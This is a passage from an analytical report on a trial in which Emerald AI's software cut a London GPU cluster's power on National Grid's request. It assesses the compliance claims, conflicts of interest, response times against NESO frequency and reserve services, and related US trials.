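The trial also metered only the racks, but the grid has to supply the whole building, including its cooling. EPRI's *Inside Flex MOSAIC™* puts cooling at 30–40% of a data centre's load, though a new AI site may need less. If cooling took 20% of the load, a site with 130 kW of racks would draw 162.5 kW. A 40% cut in rack power would then save 52 kW, or 32% of the site's load. Cooling would also use less power once the racks gave off less heat, but that could take a while, and the trial did not measure it.

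### What "100% compliance" means

The partners report that the cluster complied with all 200-plus targets. To check this, an outsider would need to know how close to each target the load had to be, how quickly it had to get there and what baseline the partners used for percentage cuts. Neither the white paper nor Williams and colleagues give a tolerance or define the baseline.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference when the load varies as much as it did in London. Suppose the cluster is drawing 110 kW when a request for a 30% cut arrives. If the baseline is the cluster's usual 130 kW, the target is 91 kW and the load has to fall by only 19 kW. If the baseline is the load just before the event, the target is 77 kW and the load has to fall by 33 kW. Both could count as a successful 30% cut. A baseline is even harder to set for a ten-hour event, because nobody can observe what the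 randomly chosen jobs would have drawn without the event.

The partners must have allowed some tolerance, at least on timing. The surprise events allowed no ramp time, but the cluster took around 40 seconds to reach one target and about a minute to reach another, and the partners counted both as met. That may well be reasonable, since no computer cluster can drop its load instantly. But a one-minute grace period would produce very different compliance figures from a five-minute one, so a contract would have to specify which applied.

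Whether a small miss matters also depends on what the network operator needs. If a cluster has a 91 kW target and briefly draws 93 kW, it misses by about 2%. An operator protecting a transformer, which takes time to overheat, might ignore that. An operator paying for the cluster to follow a signal closely might count it as an error, and might also object if the cluster drew only 85 kW.

The partners have not published how they scored the trial, so nobody can compare its "100%" result directly with that of a battery or another data centre. This does not suggest that the cluster failed to cut its load. Project FLARE, a £124,391 study by National Grid and EPRI, aims to develop a standard way to define and measure flexible demand.

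### Who ran the trial and who paid for it

Emerald AI played a large part in evaluating its own product. Its staff built the portal, helped to choose the jobs, collected the power data and used it to assess compliance. The white paper has 19 authors, of whom 13 are from Emerald AI, three from National Grid, two from Nebius and one from EPRI. The later paper by Williams and colleagues has 18 authors, who include the same 13 from Emerald AI but nobody from Nebius.

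National Grid and NVIDIA, two of the other partners, stand to gain if Emerald AI succeeds, because both hold stakes in it through their venture capital arms. Dina reported that NVIDIA also took part in Emerald AI's August 2026 funding round. Steve Smith, who welcomed the results for National Grid in the press release, is president of National Grid Partners, the arm that invested.

The blind events and Nebius's meters partly offset this. A large drop in load would have been hard to stage, because NGET and EPRI chose the timing and the meters belonged to another company. The trial is therefore good evidence that the cluster made deep cuts on request. Claims that depend on Emerald AI's own definitions, such as perfect compliance and the protection of critical jobs, are weaker.

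National Grid took part as a member of EPRI's DCFlex programme and paid for its membership through Ofgem's Network Innovation Allowance. ENA's *Annual Innovation Summary Report 2025* (2025) explains that the scheme gives each network company a set amount, within its overall budget, to try out better ways of running its network. Customers fund those budgets through their bills, so they helped to pay for National Grid's involvement. NGET spent £19.3 million on projects under the allowance in 2025/26, but neither its annual summary nor the press release states what the London trial cost or who paid for the computing time.

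## What the London cluster did in each test

The partners published results for five kinds of test and gave each cut as a percentage of the whole cluster's power. At the cluster's usual 130 kW, a 10% cut is 13 kW, a 30% cut 39 kW and a 40% cut 52 kW.

### The half-time kettle surge

When a popular television programme reaches a break, many viewers boil a kettle or open the fridge at the same moment. Grid engineers call the resulting jump in demand a "TV pickup". It still happens despite streaming. Current±'s *Energy demand saw rapid 1300MW pick up during Euro 2024 football final* describes one at half-time, and Energy Connects' *England's World Cup Opener Is Set to Cause Power Spike* reports a forecast of up to 800 MW for a match in June 2026.

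The London trial recreated the surge in electricity demand from England's Euro 2020 match against Germany in June 2021. NESO recorded rises of about 1 GW at half-time and about 1.6 GW after the final whistle. It equated the larger rise to 888,000 kettles, which works out to 1.8 kW each.

England won the match 2–0, as nen.press reported, so there was no penalty shootout. The white paper says the surge of nearly 1 GW followed one, but the figure matches the half-time surge. The mistake may come from the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany, which ended in a shootout and set off a surge of 2.8 GW.

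The system operator can prepare for a pickup because it knows when half-time is. On the day of the match, National Grid ESO (2021), as the operator was then called, forecast a half-time rise of 900 MW. Its engineers usually meet such a rise with power stations that can start quickly, especially pumped-storage hydroelectric stations, which release water from an upper reservoir through turbines. At the Euro 2024 final, hydropower supplied 700 MW of the extra 1,300 MW and batteries 300 MW.

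A data centre could do part of the same job by using less power while viewers use more. To test this, the partners sent the cluster power targets that inverted the 2021 demand curve. As the simulated demand rose, Conductor lowered the cluster's load to match. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius call the result "a perfect inverse mirror of the demand spike".

The cluster's power cut matched the shape of the surge but was much smaller. A cut of 52 kW, the largest in the trial, would offset 29 kettles, and it would take about 19,000 such clusters to offset 1 GW. The white paper also says the response neutralised the extra load "on the local substation", but that load came from kettles boiled more than four years earlier. Neither the white paper nor Williams and colleagues state in their text how many kilowatts the cluster shed in this test.

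A pickup has little effect on the jobs because it lasts only minutes. A fine-tuning run that spends ten minutes at half speed, for example, finishes five minutes late. Williams and colleagues report that high-priority jobs kept close to their normal throughput, and according to the white paper, some lower-priority jobs slowed "momentarily". The replay is better evidence of control because Conductor followed a changing target while jobs started and stopped.

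### Emergency cuts without notice

In the emergency test, NGET and EPRI sent the cluster a surprise event based on the power cut of 9 August 2019. The cluster cut its load by 30% within 40 seconds. At its usual power of 130 kW, that meant a drop to 91 kW. In a separate surprise test, it cut its load by 40%, to 78 kW, in about a minute.

Those cuts would be about 400 W and 540 W per GPU if spread evenly over the 96 GPUs. They were uneven because Conductor avoided cutting power to critical jobs where possible, so power to some GPUs must have fallen by considerably more.

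Sources give several other response times. National Grid gave a shorter time for the emergency test in its March press release, then a longer one in a later article on its website. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* uses the shorter time. Varun Sivaram, the chief executive of Emerald AI, gave another at a conference that Adshead covered. EPRI's *DCFlex*, an update on the programme's work in Europe, is the least precise.

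| Account | Cut of about 30% | Deeper cuts |
|---|---|---|
| National Grid, press release | Roughly 30 seconds | More than a third in under a minute |
| Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, white paper | Within 40 seconds | 40% in roughly one minute |
| Williams and colleagues, June paper | Within 40 seconds | 40% in about a minute |
| National Grid, later article | Under 40 seconds | More than a third in under a minute |
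| NVIDIA, customer story | Within 30 seconds | Up to 40% in under a minute |
| Sivaram, quoted by Adshead | – | More than a third within 30 seconds |
| EPRI, European update | "Within seconds" | "Within seconds" |

Most of these differences probably come from rounding and from mixing up separate tests. In another part of the trial, an immediate cut took under 30 seconds, and someone may have mistaken that time for the duration of the 30% emergency cut. Sivaram's figure may describe the same event, which would fit his remark that the signal arrived in the middle of the night. It is also unclear when the timing started. A time measured from when NGET submitted the event would be longer than one measured from Conductor's first command to the GPUs.

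The two technical accounts agree that the cluster cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds and by 40% in about a minute, so this report uses those figures. The claim of "up to 40% in under a minute" slightly overstates the speed. The rack meters were too slow to distinguish a 30-second response from a 40-second one.

### Cuts lasting for hours

Britain can also run short of power for most of a day, for example when the wind drops during a cold spell. To simulate this, the partners asked the cluster to cut its power use by 10–40% for two to ten hours. The white paper reports that the cluster followed its targets throughout each test.

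The partners' published results show that the cluster cut its power draw by 10% for ten hours. Its draw fell by 13 kW to about 117 kW, so it used 130 kilowatt-hours (kWh) less than it otherwise would have. heise's *AI Data Centers* correctly reported a reduction of a tenth, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia-backed trial shows AI data centers can flexibly adjust power use* incorrectly reported that a data centre could run "at just 10% capacity for 10 hours", which would have left the London cluster with 13 kW.

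National Grid's press release mentions cuts of "up to 40%" and requests lasting "up to 10 hours" without specifying that these were different events, so readers could wrongly conclude that the cluster held a 40% cut for ten hours. That would have reduced its energy use by 520 kWh, four times the reduction in the published test, and none of the partners reports doing it. They also don't report how long each of the other cuts lasted. The range they give implies that the cluster held a 40% cut for at least two hours, but doesn't show how much longer it could have continued.

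The white paper compares these long cuts favourably with batteries, which it says typically discharge for two to four hours. Those times are for full output, and a battery lasts longer if it discharges more slowly. A battery that can supply 52 kW for four hours could supply 13 kW for sixteen. The cluster's real advantage is that it has no store of energy to run out. Instead, it builds up a backlog of work, and a cut can last only as long as the owners of that work will wait.

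The partners measured the effect on jobs most precisely in the ten-hour test, where the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal throughput (the work a job completes per second). Over ten hours, the 1.2% loss amounts to about seven minutes' work.

Throughput of 98.8% is still a loss. Sivaram said at the conference that critical workloads run at "100% throughput" through a long cut in power, and according to NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*, high-priority jobs in the kettle test ran at "peak throughput". The strictest tier that Colangelo and colleagues used in Phoenix allowed no reduction in throughput, so a job at 98.8% would have missed that standard unless the difference was within its normal variation.

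The 98.8% figure also comes from the smallest cut in the range. For the 30% and 40% cuts, the white paper and the June paper state that critical jobs kept their performance but give no percentage.

### What the lower-priority jobs gave up

Almost all of the reduction came from the other jobs, which the accounts describe much less precisely. Williams and colleagues write that Conductor delayed some of them to off-peak periods, and the white paper gives the example of late night, when the wind may be stronger. Neither gives figures in its text for how much these jobs slowed or how late they finished. The white paper charts the power of individual jobs during one test, but power is a poor guide to progress because capping a GPU usually cuts its speed by a smaller percentage than its power.

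A rough calculation shows how much Conductor must have cut the other jobs' power. It assumes, as in the earlier examples, that the GPUs normally draw 100 kW of the cluster's 130 kW, and that a paused GPU still draws a fifth of its normal power. If critical jobs keep running at full power, enough of the cluster must be running other jobs for Conductor to make the cut. The table shows the most GPU power that critical jobs could have used in each case. The last column assumes that the other jobs, instead of pausing, run at half speed on 40% of their normal power, close to what researchers measured for inference on an H200.

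| Cut in cluster power | Critical jobs' largest share if all others pause | Critical jobs' largest share if all others run at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (13 kW) | 84% | 78% |
| 30% (39 kW) | 51% | 35% |
| 40% (52 kW) | 35% | 13% |

On these assumptions, critical jobs used at most about a third of the GPU power when the cluster made its 40% cut, and probably less, since caps are the quicker control. The cluster would have lost 43% of its normal output during the cut if the other jobs ran at half speed, and 65% if they stopped. A cluster running only critical jobs could not have made the cut without slowing them.

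"Without disrupting critical workloads" therefore means only that the highest-priority jobs ran at close to normal speed, because enough other jobs slowed down or waited. It does not mean that the data centre did as much work as usual. The press release keeps the word "critical", but National Grid's later article says the cuts happened "while workloads continued as normal", which cannot be true of the jobs that Conductor slowed. Similarly, heise reported that the cluster did not have to interrupt any AI calculations, although Conductor could pause jobs.

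These jobs still had to do much of the missed work after an event. Sivaram gave the example of a fine-tuning run that "can be delayed by an hour". A power reading taken during the event therefore overstates how much energy the cluster saves.

If critical jobs used half of the GPU power in the ten-hour test, the other jobs would have had to cut their power from 50 kW to 37 kW. Caps would have slowed those other jobs by about 15% and left them about an hour and a half behind at the end, assuming the same relation between power and speed as in the earlier examples. Catching up at full speed would have taken about 73 kWh. The cluster drew 130 kWh less during the event, so 73 kWh of that would have been postponed and the other 57 kWh saved, because capped GPUs do more work per unit of energy.

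Pausing jobs increases the total energy needed to finish them, because their GPUs still draw power while idle. To cut the cluster's power use by 13 kW for ten hours, Conductor could pause jobs that normally draw about 16 kW, leaving their GPUs idle at about 3 kW. The jobs would still need their full ten hours of computing afterwards, so the cluster would use about 33 kWh more than if they had run without a pause.

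Postponing demand is usually enough for the grid operator. If a transformer is at its limit on a winter evening, its load falls by the same amount whether the cluster saves the energy or uses it at 3 a.m. But the data centre can catch up only if it has idle GPUs later. In London, the scheduler kept the GPUs busy, so each delayed job took the place of another when it ran later. In a commercial data centre that is busy around the clock, some of the postponed work would in effect be lost.

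### Four unannounced events in ten hours

A power station or battery that sells services to a grid operator has to respond repeatedly, so NGET and EPRI sent the cluster four unannounced events within ten hours. Two called for an immediate cut. According to the white paper, the cluster completed one in under 30 seconds and the other in under 70, and it held the longer events to the end "without deviation". Because jobs were constantly starting and stopping, "without deviation" must mean that the load stayed close enough to the target for the partners to accept it.

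The June paper gives times of under 40 seconds and one minute for the two immediate cuts. The first pair of figures is compatible, since anything under 30 seconds is also under 40. The difference between the second pair matters more, because a 70-second cut would break a contract with a one-minute limit. Neither account gives the depth of these two cuts in its text. The slower one may be the 40% cut that took "roughly one minute", although the white paper describes that as a separate test.

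Repeated events are harder to handle because jobs slowed for the first event have less slack left for the next. In the Phoenix tiers, a Flex 2 job may lose up to 25% of its average throughput, or 90 minutes' worth of work over six hours. If a two-hour event halves the job's speed, it uses up 60 of those minutes. A second two-hour event in the same six hours could then slow the job by only 25%, so Conductor would have to find the rest of the power reduction elsewhere.

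The test was easier for the London cluster than that example suggests, because new jobs kept arriving, each with its full allowance. The test shows that Conductor could take a new instruction soon after finishing the last and find enough power to cut each time. EPRI is suitably cautious, calling such data centres a continuously dispatchable resource "at least for short periods of time". A week of shortages, with several events every day, would frustrate the jobs' owners far more.

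### Following a carbon signal every five minutes

In the other tests, the partners asked the cluster to use less power because the grid was short of it. For the carbon test, they had Conductor follow the carbon intensity of Britain's electricity supply, using figures updated every five minutes. Carbon intensity falls when wind and solar farms produce more and rises when gas-fired power stations do.

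According to the white paper, the cluster tracked the signal, drawing less power when the supply was dirtier and more when it was cleaner. This required steadiness more than speed, because a controller that overreacts to frequent changes will repeatedly swing above and below its target. The paper gives no figure for how closely the load followed the signal.

EPRI reports that the cluster reduced the associated emissions by more than 10% "during the test period". The lasting reduction depends on what happened to the postponed work. In a hypothetical eight-hour test where each kilowatt-hour causes 200 grams of carbon dioxide for the first four hours and 100 grams for the next four, a cluster drawing a steady 130 kW would cause 156 kg of emissions. Cutting its load by 20% in the first four hours would avoid about 21 kg, or 13%. But if the cluster used all of the saved energy after the test,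 still at 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would cause another 10 kg, and the net reduction would be about 7%.

If the cluster was already running at full power during the cleaner hours of the test, it could not have made up that energy then. EPRI does not say whether its figure accounts for work that ran after the test.

The average carbon intensity of the supply also differs from the emissions avoided by using a little less power. When demand falls, wind farms normally keep generating and the operator turns down a plant it can control, often one that burns gas. Cutting 13 kW on a fairly windy day could therefore avoid more emissions per kilowatt-hour than the average, and running the postponed work later could also cause more than the average. If gas plants would have adjusted their output in both periods, moving the work would have made little difference to emissions, however closely the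 cluster followed its signal.

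## How the response times compare with what the grid needs in an emergency

The cluster took 40 seconds to cut its power demand by 30%. The batteries that Britain relies on to stop a fall in grid frequency must deliver their full power within one second, so the cluster was about 40 times too slow for that. It was fast enough for some of the slower work of bringing the frequency back up afterwards, which batteries also do. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius nevertheless call the cut "a reflex speed comparable to industrial battery storage", and say AI data centres could help to stop a collapse in grid frequency.

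### Why frequency falls when a power station fails

Large power stations generate alternating current with heavy rotors that spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the whole British grid. When a station fails, customers keep drawing the same power. The missing energy comes from the motion of the remaining rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls everywhere.

The energy stored in the spinning machines, which engineers discuss under the name of inertia, determines how fast this happens:

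Initial fall (Hz per second) = 50 × lost generation ÷ (2 × stored energy)

According to National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), the system had about 210 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that day. A sudden loss of 1 GW would have lowered the frequency by about 0.12 Hz per second. The system operator's licence requires it to keep the frequency within 1% of 50 Hz. At 0.12 Hz per second, the frequency would have fallen below the lower limit of 49.5 Hz in about four seconds, or about two seconds with half as much stored energy.

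### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as intended. But faulty turbine controls at the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station shut down because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Small generators on local networks also disconnected.

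The table shows what followed, with the London cluster's 30% cut added as if it had begun at the moment of the strike.

| Time | Seconds after strike | Event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | 0 | Lightning strikes; Hornsea loses 737 MW and small generators 150 MW | 50.0 Hz |
| 16:52:34 | 1 | Little Barford loses 244 MW and more small generators 350 MW | Falling |
| 16:52:44 | 11 | Automatic response reaches at least 650 MW | Falling |
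| 16:52:58 | 25 | The fall stops | 49.1 Hz |
| **16:53:13** | **40** | **A 30% cut like London's would be complete** | **49.1–49.2 Hz** |
| 16:53:18 | 45 | Frequency is recovering | 49.2 Hz |
| 16:53:31 | 58 | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down, losing 210 MW | Falling again |
| 16:53:49 | 76 | Relays disconnect 931 MW of demand | 48.8 Hz |
| 16:53:58 | 85 | A second gas turbine shuts down, losing 187 MW | – |
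| 16:54:20 | 107 | Control room starts instructing generators to restore the frequency | – |
| 16:57:15 | 282 | Frequency is back to normal | 50.0 Hz |

As a last resort, relays cut off whole neighbourhoods at 48.8 Hz to save the rest of the system. About 1.1 million customers lost power, and all had it back by 17:37. About 60 trains had also shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician to visit.

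Hornsea and Little Barford lost 981 MW in the first second, just under the 1,000 MW for which National Grid ESO was holding backup power. Their total loss reached 1.38 GW only after Little Barford's two gas turbines shut down, one about a minute after the strike and the other about 30 seconds later. The white paper is therefore slightly wrong to say that the two sites lost 1.38 GW "within seconds", far more than the largest single loss that the operator had prepared for.

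By the formula above, losing the two large plants alone would have lowered the frequency by 0.117 Hz per second. Losing the first 150 MW of small generators as well raised the rate to 0.135, above the 0.125 at which protection disconnected many other small generators. Another 350 MW disconnected within about a second of the strike. A fast response has to act before a fall in frequency causes further losses like these, so a cut in demand that takes 40 seconds is too late.

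### Would a 40-second cut have helped?

A reduction in demand that took 40 seconds would have come 15 seconds after the first fall stopped, but 36 seconds before the relays disconnected customers. It could therefore have helped to prevent the second fall, which did the most damage.

The loss of the first gas turbine left supply 210 MW short of demand. On a system with that much stored energy, a shortfall of this size lowers the frequency by about 0.025 Hz per second, or 0.45 Hz in 18 seconds. The actual drop was similar, from about 49.2 Hz to 48.8 Hz. If data centres had already cut 210 MW, in addition to the response the operator was holding, the frequency would probably have stayed above the level that triggered the disconnections. If each data centre cut its demand by 30%, this would have required 700 MW of AI data centres, or about 5,400 clusters the size of London's.

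That estimate assumes that the data centres would have started cutting their demand at the moment of the strike. In the London trial, NGET and EPRI started each event through a web portal, and neither published account describes equipment that measured the frequency and acted on it. In 2019, the control room began calling on about 400 MW of reserve at 16:53 and sent its main instructions at 16:54:20. A data centre that received an instruction at 16:54:20 and took 40 seconds to cut its demand would have finished at 16:55:00, more than a minute after the disconnections.

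So the trial does not support the claim about stopping a collapse, even though its emergency test was modelled on the 2019 event. To support it, the partners would have had to trigger the cut in demand from a frequency measurement and time the response from that measurement.

### What NESO buys

NESO's *Slow Reserve* explains the two kinds of help that NESO pays for. Frequency response starts automatically when the grid's frequency changes. Reserve starts when the control room instructs it, and takes over from frequency response. The table compares the main services with three response times from the London trial: 30 seconds for the quickest surprise event, 40 seconds for the emergency test and 70 seconds for the slowest immediate cut.

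| Service | Full delivery within | Minimum size | How long it must last | London times fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment | 1 second | 1 MW | 15 minutes | None |
| Dynamic Moderation | 1 second | 1 MW | 30 minutes | None |
| Dynamic Regulation | 10 seconds | 1 MW | 60 minutes | None |
| Static Firm Frequency Response | 30 seconds | 0.1 MW | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Quick Reserve | 1 minute | 1 MW | The contracted window | 30 and 40 seconds |
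| Slow Reserve | 15 minutes | 1 MW | The contracted window, with some exceptions | All three |

The London cluster was too small for any of these services. Its deepest cut was 52 kW (0.052 MW), so two such clusters could reach the 0.1 MW minimum and twenty could reach 1 MW. NESO lets providers of the dynamic and reserve services combine sites in the same region to reach the minimum. Size would not stop a commercial data centre from taking part, since a single 130 MW site that cut its load by 40% would offer 52 MW.

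### Stopping a fall in frequency

The three dynamic services adjust their output continuously as the frequency changes. Moderation and Regulation deal with everyday variations, and Containment with sudden large losses. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* requires Containment and Moderation to start within half a second, and Regulation within two seconds. Under NESO's *Dynamic Response Services Provider Guidance* (2024), a Containment provider delivers 5% of its contracted power when the frequency is 0.2 Hz away from 50 Hz, rising to 100% when it is 0.5 Hz away.

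Dynamic Containment began in October 2020, so it was not available in August 2019. Relton recounts in *A milestone moment* that an interconnector bringing in 1,000 MW failed less than 24 hours after the launch, and the 139 MW of batteries on contract responded in under a second. By this standard, the London data centre's response speed was not comparable to that of industrial batteries.

Static Firm Frequency Response is the most realistic of the automatic services for a data centre because the provider doesn't have to keep adjusting its response as the frequency changes. A relay trips once, and the provider then delivers a fixed amount of power or a fixed cut in demand. NESO's *Static FFR Testing Guidance* sets the trigger at 49.65 Hz and requires the provider to deliver the full response within 30 seconds and hold it until 30 minutes after the trigger.

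The service has also become easier to enter. NESO's *30-minute procurement of Dynamic Response services* (2026) lists a minimum size of 0.1 MW from 31 July 2026, although NESO's *Static Firm Frequency Response (SFFR)* web page still gives the old minimum of 1 MW. Ofgem (2026) notes that providers are paid for being available, whether or not a fall in frequency triggers their response.

The London trial came close to the required speed but did not clearly reach it, since only one of the two technical accounts gives a time under 30 seconds for its fastest power reduction. A provider would also need a margin in case its response falls short. On 9 August 2019, the static service was holding 261 MW of secondary response, the slower of the operator's two kinds, but delivered only 67% of it.

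### Restoring the frequency afterwards

Quick Reserve is a much better match. Control-room engineers dispatch it by hand, and NESO's *Quick Reserve (Phase 2) Guidance Document* (2026) gives providers up to a minute to deliver in full. The document also lists TV pickups among the service's uses, so London's kettle test resembled Quick Reserve most closely. The 30% emergency cut would have met the time limit with 20 seconds to spare. The 40% cut, at "roughly one minute", was borderline, and the 70-second cut would have missed the limit.

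The comparison with batteries makes some sense for this service. Modo Energy (2024), an energy research company, judged before the service began that only batteries and pumped-storage hydroelectricity could ramp quickly enough for it. A data centre that can shed load in 40 seconds could compete with them. Williams and colleagues make a narrower claim than the white paper. They compare the cluster's speed with "some reserve, emergency demand response, and other fast grid support programs", and the results support this narrower claim.

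Besides responding quickly enough, a Quick Reserve provider must tell NESO an hour ahead what load it expects to draw, and NESO measures the cut against that figure. The provider faces a penalty if it delivers less than 95% or more than 120% of the cut it promised. A cluster that had declared 130 kW and promised a 39 kW cut would have to bring its load to between about 83 and 93 kW. That would be hard for a cluster whose jobs start and stop at random. Conductor would have to keep the load close to the declared figure even before an instruction arrived.

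NESO also requires a power reading every second. Nebius's rack meters reported every 20 seconds at best, so a commercial site would need faster meters. Until September 2025, the service was closed to units outside the Balancing Mechanism, NESO's main real-time market. NESO's *Quick Reserve* page confirms that these units can now take part.

Slow Reserve is meant to bring the frequency back to within 0.2 Hz of normal within 15 minutes of a large loss. It allows up to 15 minutes for a response, and every cut in London was easily fast enough. How long a cut can last matters more here than how quickly it happens. For an initial period, NESO's *Slow Reserve Guidance Document* (2026) groups the contracts for extra generation or reduced demand into windows of four and a half to six hours, though a provider may stop earlier if it has declared a shorter limit.

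Of the services in the table, this is the closest to London's long tests. The cluster's published ten-hour cut would outlast the longest window, but it was only 13 kW deep, so a provider would need 77 such clusters to offer 1 MW. It would need fewer if the jobs' owners accepted a deeper cut for that long. The competition is also different, with gas plants winning 75% of the 1,800 MW that NESO bought in the first auction, according to Modo Energy's *Slow Reserve day one* (2026). A data centre could replace some of that gas, but it would gain nothing from responding in 40 seconds.

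### Relieving an overloaded line or substation

A transformer or cable can be overloaded even when the grid's frequency is normal. Unless the overload is severe, the operator has minutes to reduce the load. Local network companies buy flexibility on that timescale. SP Electricity North West's *Flexibility Services Monthly Tenders 2026 Appendix 2 Technical Specification*, for example, specifies response times in minutes.

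All three London times would be quick enough for such a service. The network companies buy it mainly to put off building new equipment, according to National Grid Electricity Distribution's *Distribution Flexibility Services Procurement Report 2025/26*, which covers National Grid's local networks. This use is also the most directly relevant to new connections, and the London cuts in demand lasting two to ten hours are more relevant evidence for it than the 40-second test.

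### Batteries for the first seconds

A data centre could still help to stop a fall in frequency if a battery supplied power while its GPUs slowed down. Many sites already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which keep the computers running when the mains fails until standby generators start. When the relays cut off Newcastle Airport for 18 minutes in 2019, its UPS and generators kept essential services going.

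The battery would need to supply little energy. If a data centre promised a 1 MW cut and its load fell steadily over 40 seconds, a battery that started at 1 MW and tapered off as the GPUs slowed would supply about 5.6 kWh. A battery providing Dynamic Containment on its own would need 250 kWh to deliver 1 MW for the full 15 minutes.

The controls are harder, because a UPS built only to take over when the mains fails would need new equipment to detect a small change in frequency and respond in proportion within a second. The operator would also have to send NESO 20 performance readings a second and keep enough charge for a real power cut. NESO's rules allow batteries and let providers test several assets as one unit, so combining a UPS battery with GPUs seems possible in principle, though the London partners did not report testing this. An owner with a large enough battery could sell Dynamic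 Containment without slowing any jobs, so the main benefit of adding the GPUs would be to allow a smaller battery or a longer response.

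## Trials of the same software in the United States

Emerald AI has also tested Conductor in four American trials. Unlike the London trial, these included requests that need an immediate answer and a cut in power use lasting 24 hours. Only two of the four have detailed published results, one in Phoenix and one that linked data centres in Virginia and Illinois.

### A three-hour cut in Phoenix

The Phoenix trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data centre. Conductor controlled 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which together could draw up to 102 kW. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and the Salt River Project, helped set the requirements. They wanted power use to fall during the hours when air conditioning pushes the city's demand to its peak.

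The cluster had to cut its power to 25% below its average base load and hold it there for three hours, with each ramp taking 15 minutes. It also had to stay below its earlier level after the event. Otherwise the delayed jobs could speed up together and create a new peak just after the old one, an effect known as snap-back.

The team timed one event to Arizona Public Service's peak on 1 May and another to the Salt River Project's peak on 3 May. Colangelo and colleagues report that the cluster met the requirements both times. NVIDIA writes that the cluster cut its power "immediately", but the reduction was ramped over 15 minutes.

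The peaks were real, but the utilities, unlike NGET and EPRI in London, did not control the cluster. Conductor got its grid data from Amperon, a forecasting company, so the team could anticipate each peak. In a webinar for state energy officials and regulators, Emerald AI (2025) said it would build a full data link to the utility in later demonstrations.

The team also replayed an emergency from August 2020, when a power plant failed during a heatwave and California's grid operator called on its reserves. Conductor first cut the cluster's power by 15%, then by a further 10 percentage points. The published chart averages power over five minutes, so it can show the size of the two cuts but not whether the cluster responded within seconds.

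The team ran 33 experiments of three to six hours each, with 212 jobs in total. Colangelo and colleagues report that every experiment achieved the required power cut and no job slowed by more than its flexibility tier allowed. If the experiments were independent, 33 successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 9%, by the calculation used earlier for London's 22 events. They were not fully independent, because they used one cluster and a few kinds of job that the team had profiled beforehand.

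The tiers also set loose limits on how much jobs could slow down. The team used four mixes of jobs and put most of the training jobs in the tier that allowed a 50% loss of throughput. If every machine counts equally, the tiers allowed the four mixes to lose between 25% and 38% of their total throughput. A 25% power cut usually reduces throughput by less than that when Conductor uses power caps. In a six-hour experiment, jobs could also raise their average throughput outside the three-hour event. Keeping every job within its limit would have been much harder if customers had accepted only a 10% slowdown.

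Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that some customers may refuse any slowdown and that Conductor did not adjust real-time inference. They also call for larger trials that measure whole data centres and cover several sites, and for tests of other grid services, such as the continuous small adjustments that keep frequency steady.

The results later appeared in *Nature Energy* (2026), and Emerald AI describes them as the first peer-reviewed evidence that AI data centres can adjust their power use. The company has since reported a larger reduction for the Phoenix trial, 40%, in slides it presented in June 2026. That figure may come from one of the other experiments, but the two events timed to the utilities' peaks each cut power by 25%.

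### Moving requests from Virginia to Illinois

In the week of 15 December 2025, the same month as the London trial, Emerald AI tested sending some chatbot requests to a data centre elsewhere, because an operator cannot delay such requests until the evening peak has passed.

The team used two Oracle data centres, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, Illinois. Each had a 60 kW cluster of 80 H100 GPUs running the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A program called a load balancer chose where to send each request based on how quickly each cluster was responding.

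The test simulated a winter peak on the network of Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Ashburn. Over 15 minutes, Conductor lowered the power limit on every Ashburn GPU to 375 W (the H100's maximum is 700 W), then held it there for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, the load balancer sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Williams and colleagues report that 10% of Ashburn's traffic moved.

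The team reported each cluster's delay separately. For requests that stayed in Ashburn, the average time to the first word of an answer increased by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a person to notice. In Chicago, the delay rose briefly when the extra requests arrived, then fell once the cluster had brought more GPUs into use. Williams and colleagues also tracked how long complete answers took, but they give no figure for this in their text.

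This was a test of live inference, since the models had to answer each request as it came in. The requests came from NVIDIA's AIPerf, a benchmarking program, and not from real users. The test still went further than the London trial, which had no live inference jobs.

Most of the power saving in Ashburn probably came from the caps, which lowered the GPUs' maximum power draw from 56 kW to 30 kW. Williams and colleagues do not state how much the cluster's actual power fell. The requests moved to Chicago added about 3 kW there. If they needed about as much power in Ashburn, moving them saved Ashburn only about 3 kW, or 5% of its load.

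EPRI, which ran the trial as part of DCFlex, gives different figures. *Flexible Data Center Design* (EPRI, 2026) reports that "up to 100%" of the load moved and that each site had 32 nodes (servers). H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs, so 80 GPUs would fill only ten nodes. EPRI may be describing another test from the same week, or it may mean that Chicago took on all of the load that the team intended to move. The 10% figure is safer to use because Williams and colleagues explain how they obtained it.

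### Would moving requests help Britain?

Dominion and ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, both belong to PJM, which balances electricity supply and demand across all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Moving the requests from Dominion's area to ComEd's therefore helped Dominion's network without reducing the total that PJM had to supply. Similarly, if a British operator moved requests from London to Leeds, it would relieve the network in London but leave national demand about the same.

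This could be enough to get a data centre connected. In the earlier invented example, a substation with 100 MW of secure capacity faced 112 MW of demand on the coldest evening. The data centre could shed the extra 12 MW by sending requests to Leeds, if the electricity network there had spare capacity. But demand in Leeds also peaks on cold winter evenings, so the planner there would have to count the Leeds site at its full load, including the requests from London.

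Moving requests within Britain would do almost nothing in a national shortage. If NESO paid the London site for reserve and the load reappeared in Leeds, NESO would still be short of power. The data centre's operator would have to slow its GPUs, as Conductor did in Ashburn, or send the requests abroad. Moving requests within Britain can help, though, when Scottish wind farms produce more power than the lines to England can carry. A Scottish data centre could then use some of the surplus while an English one drew less.

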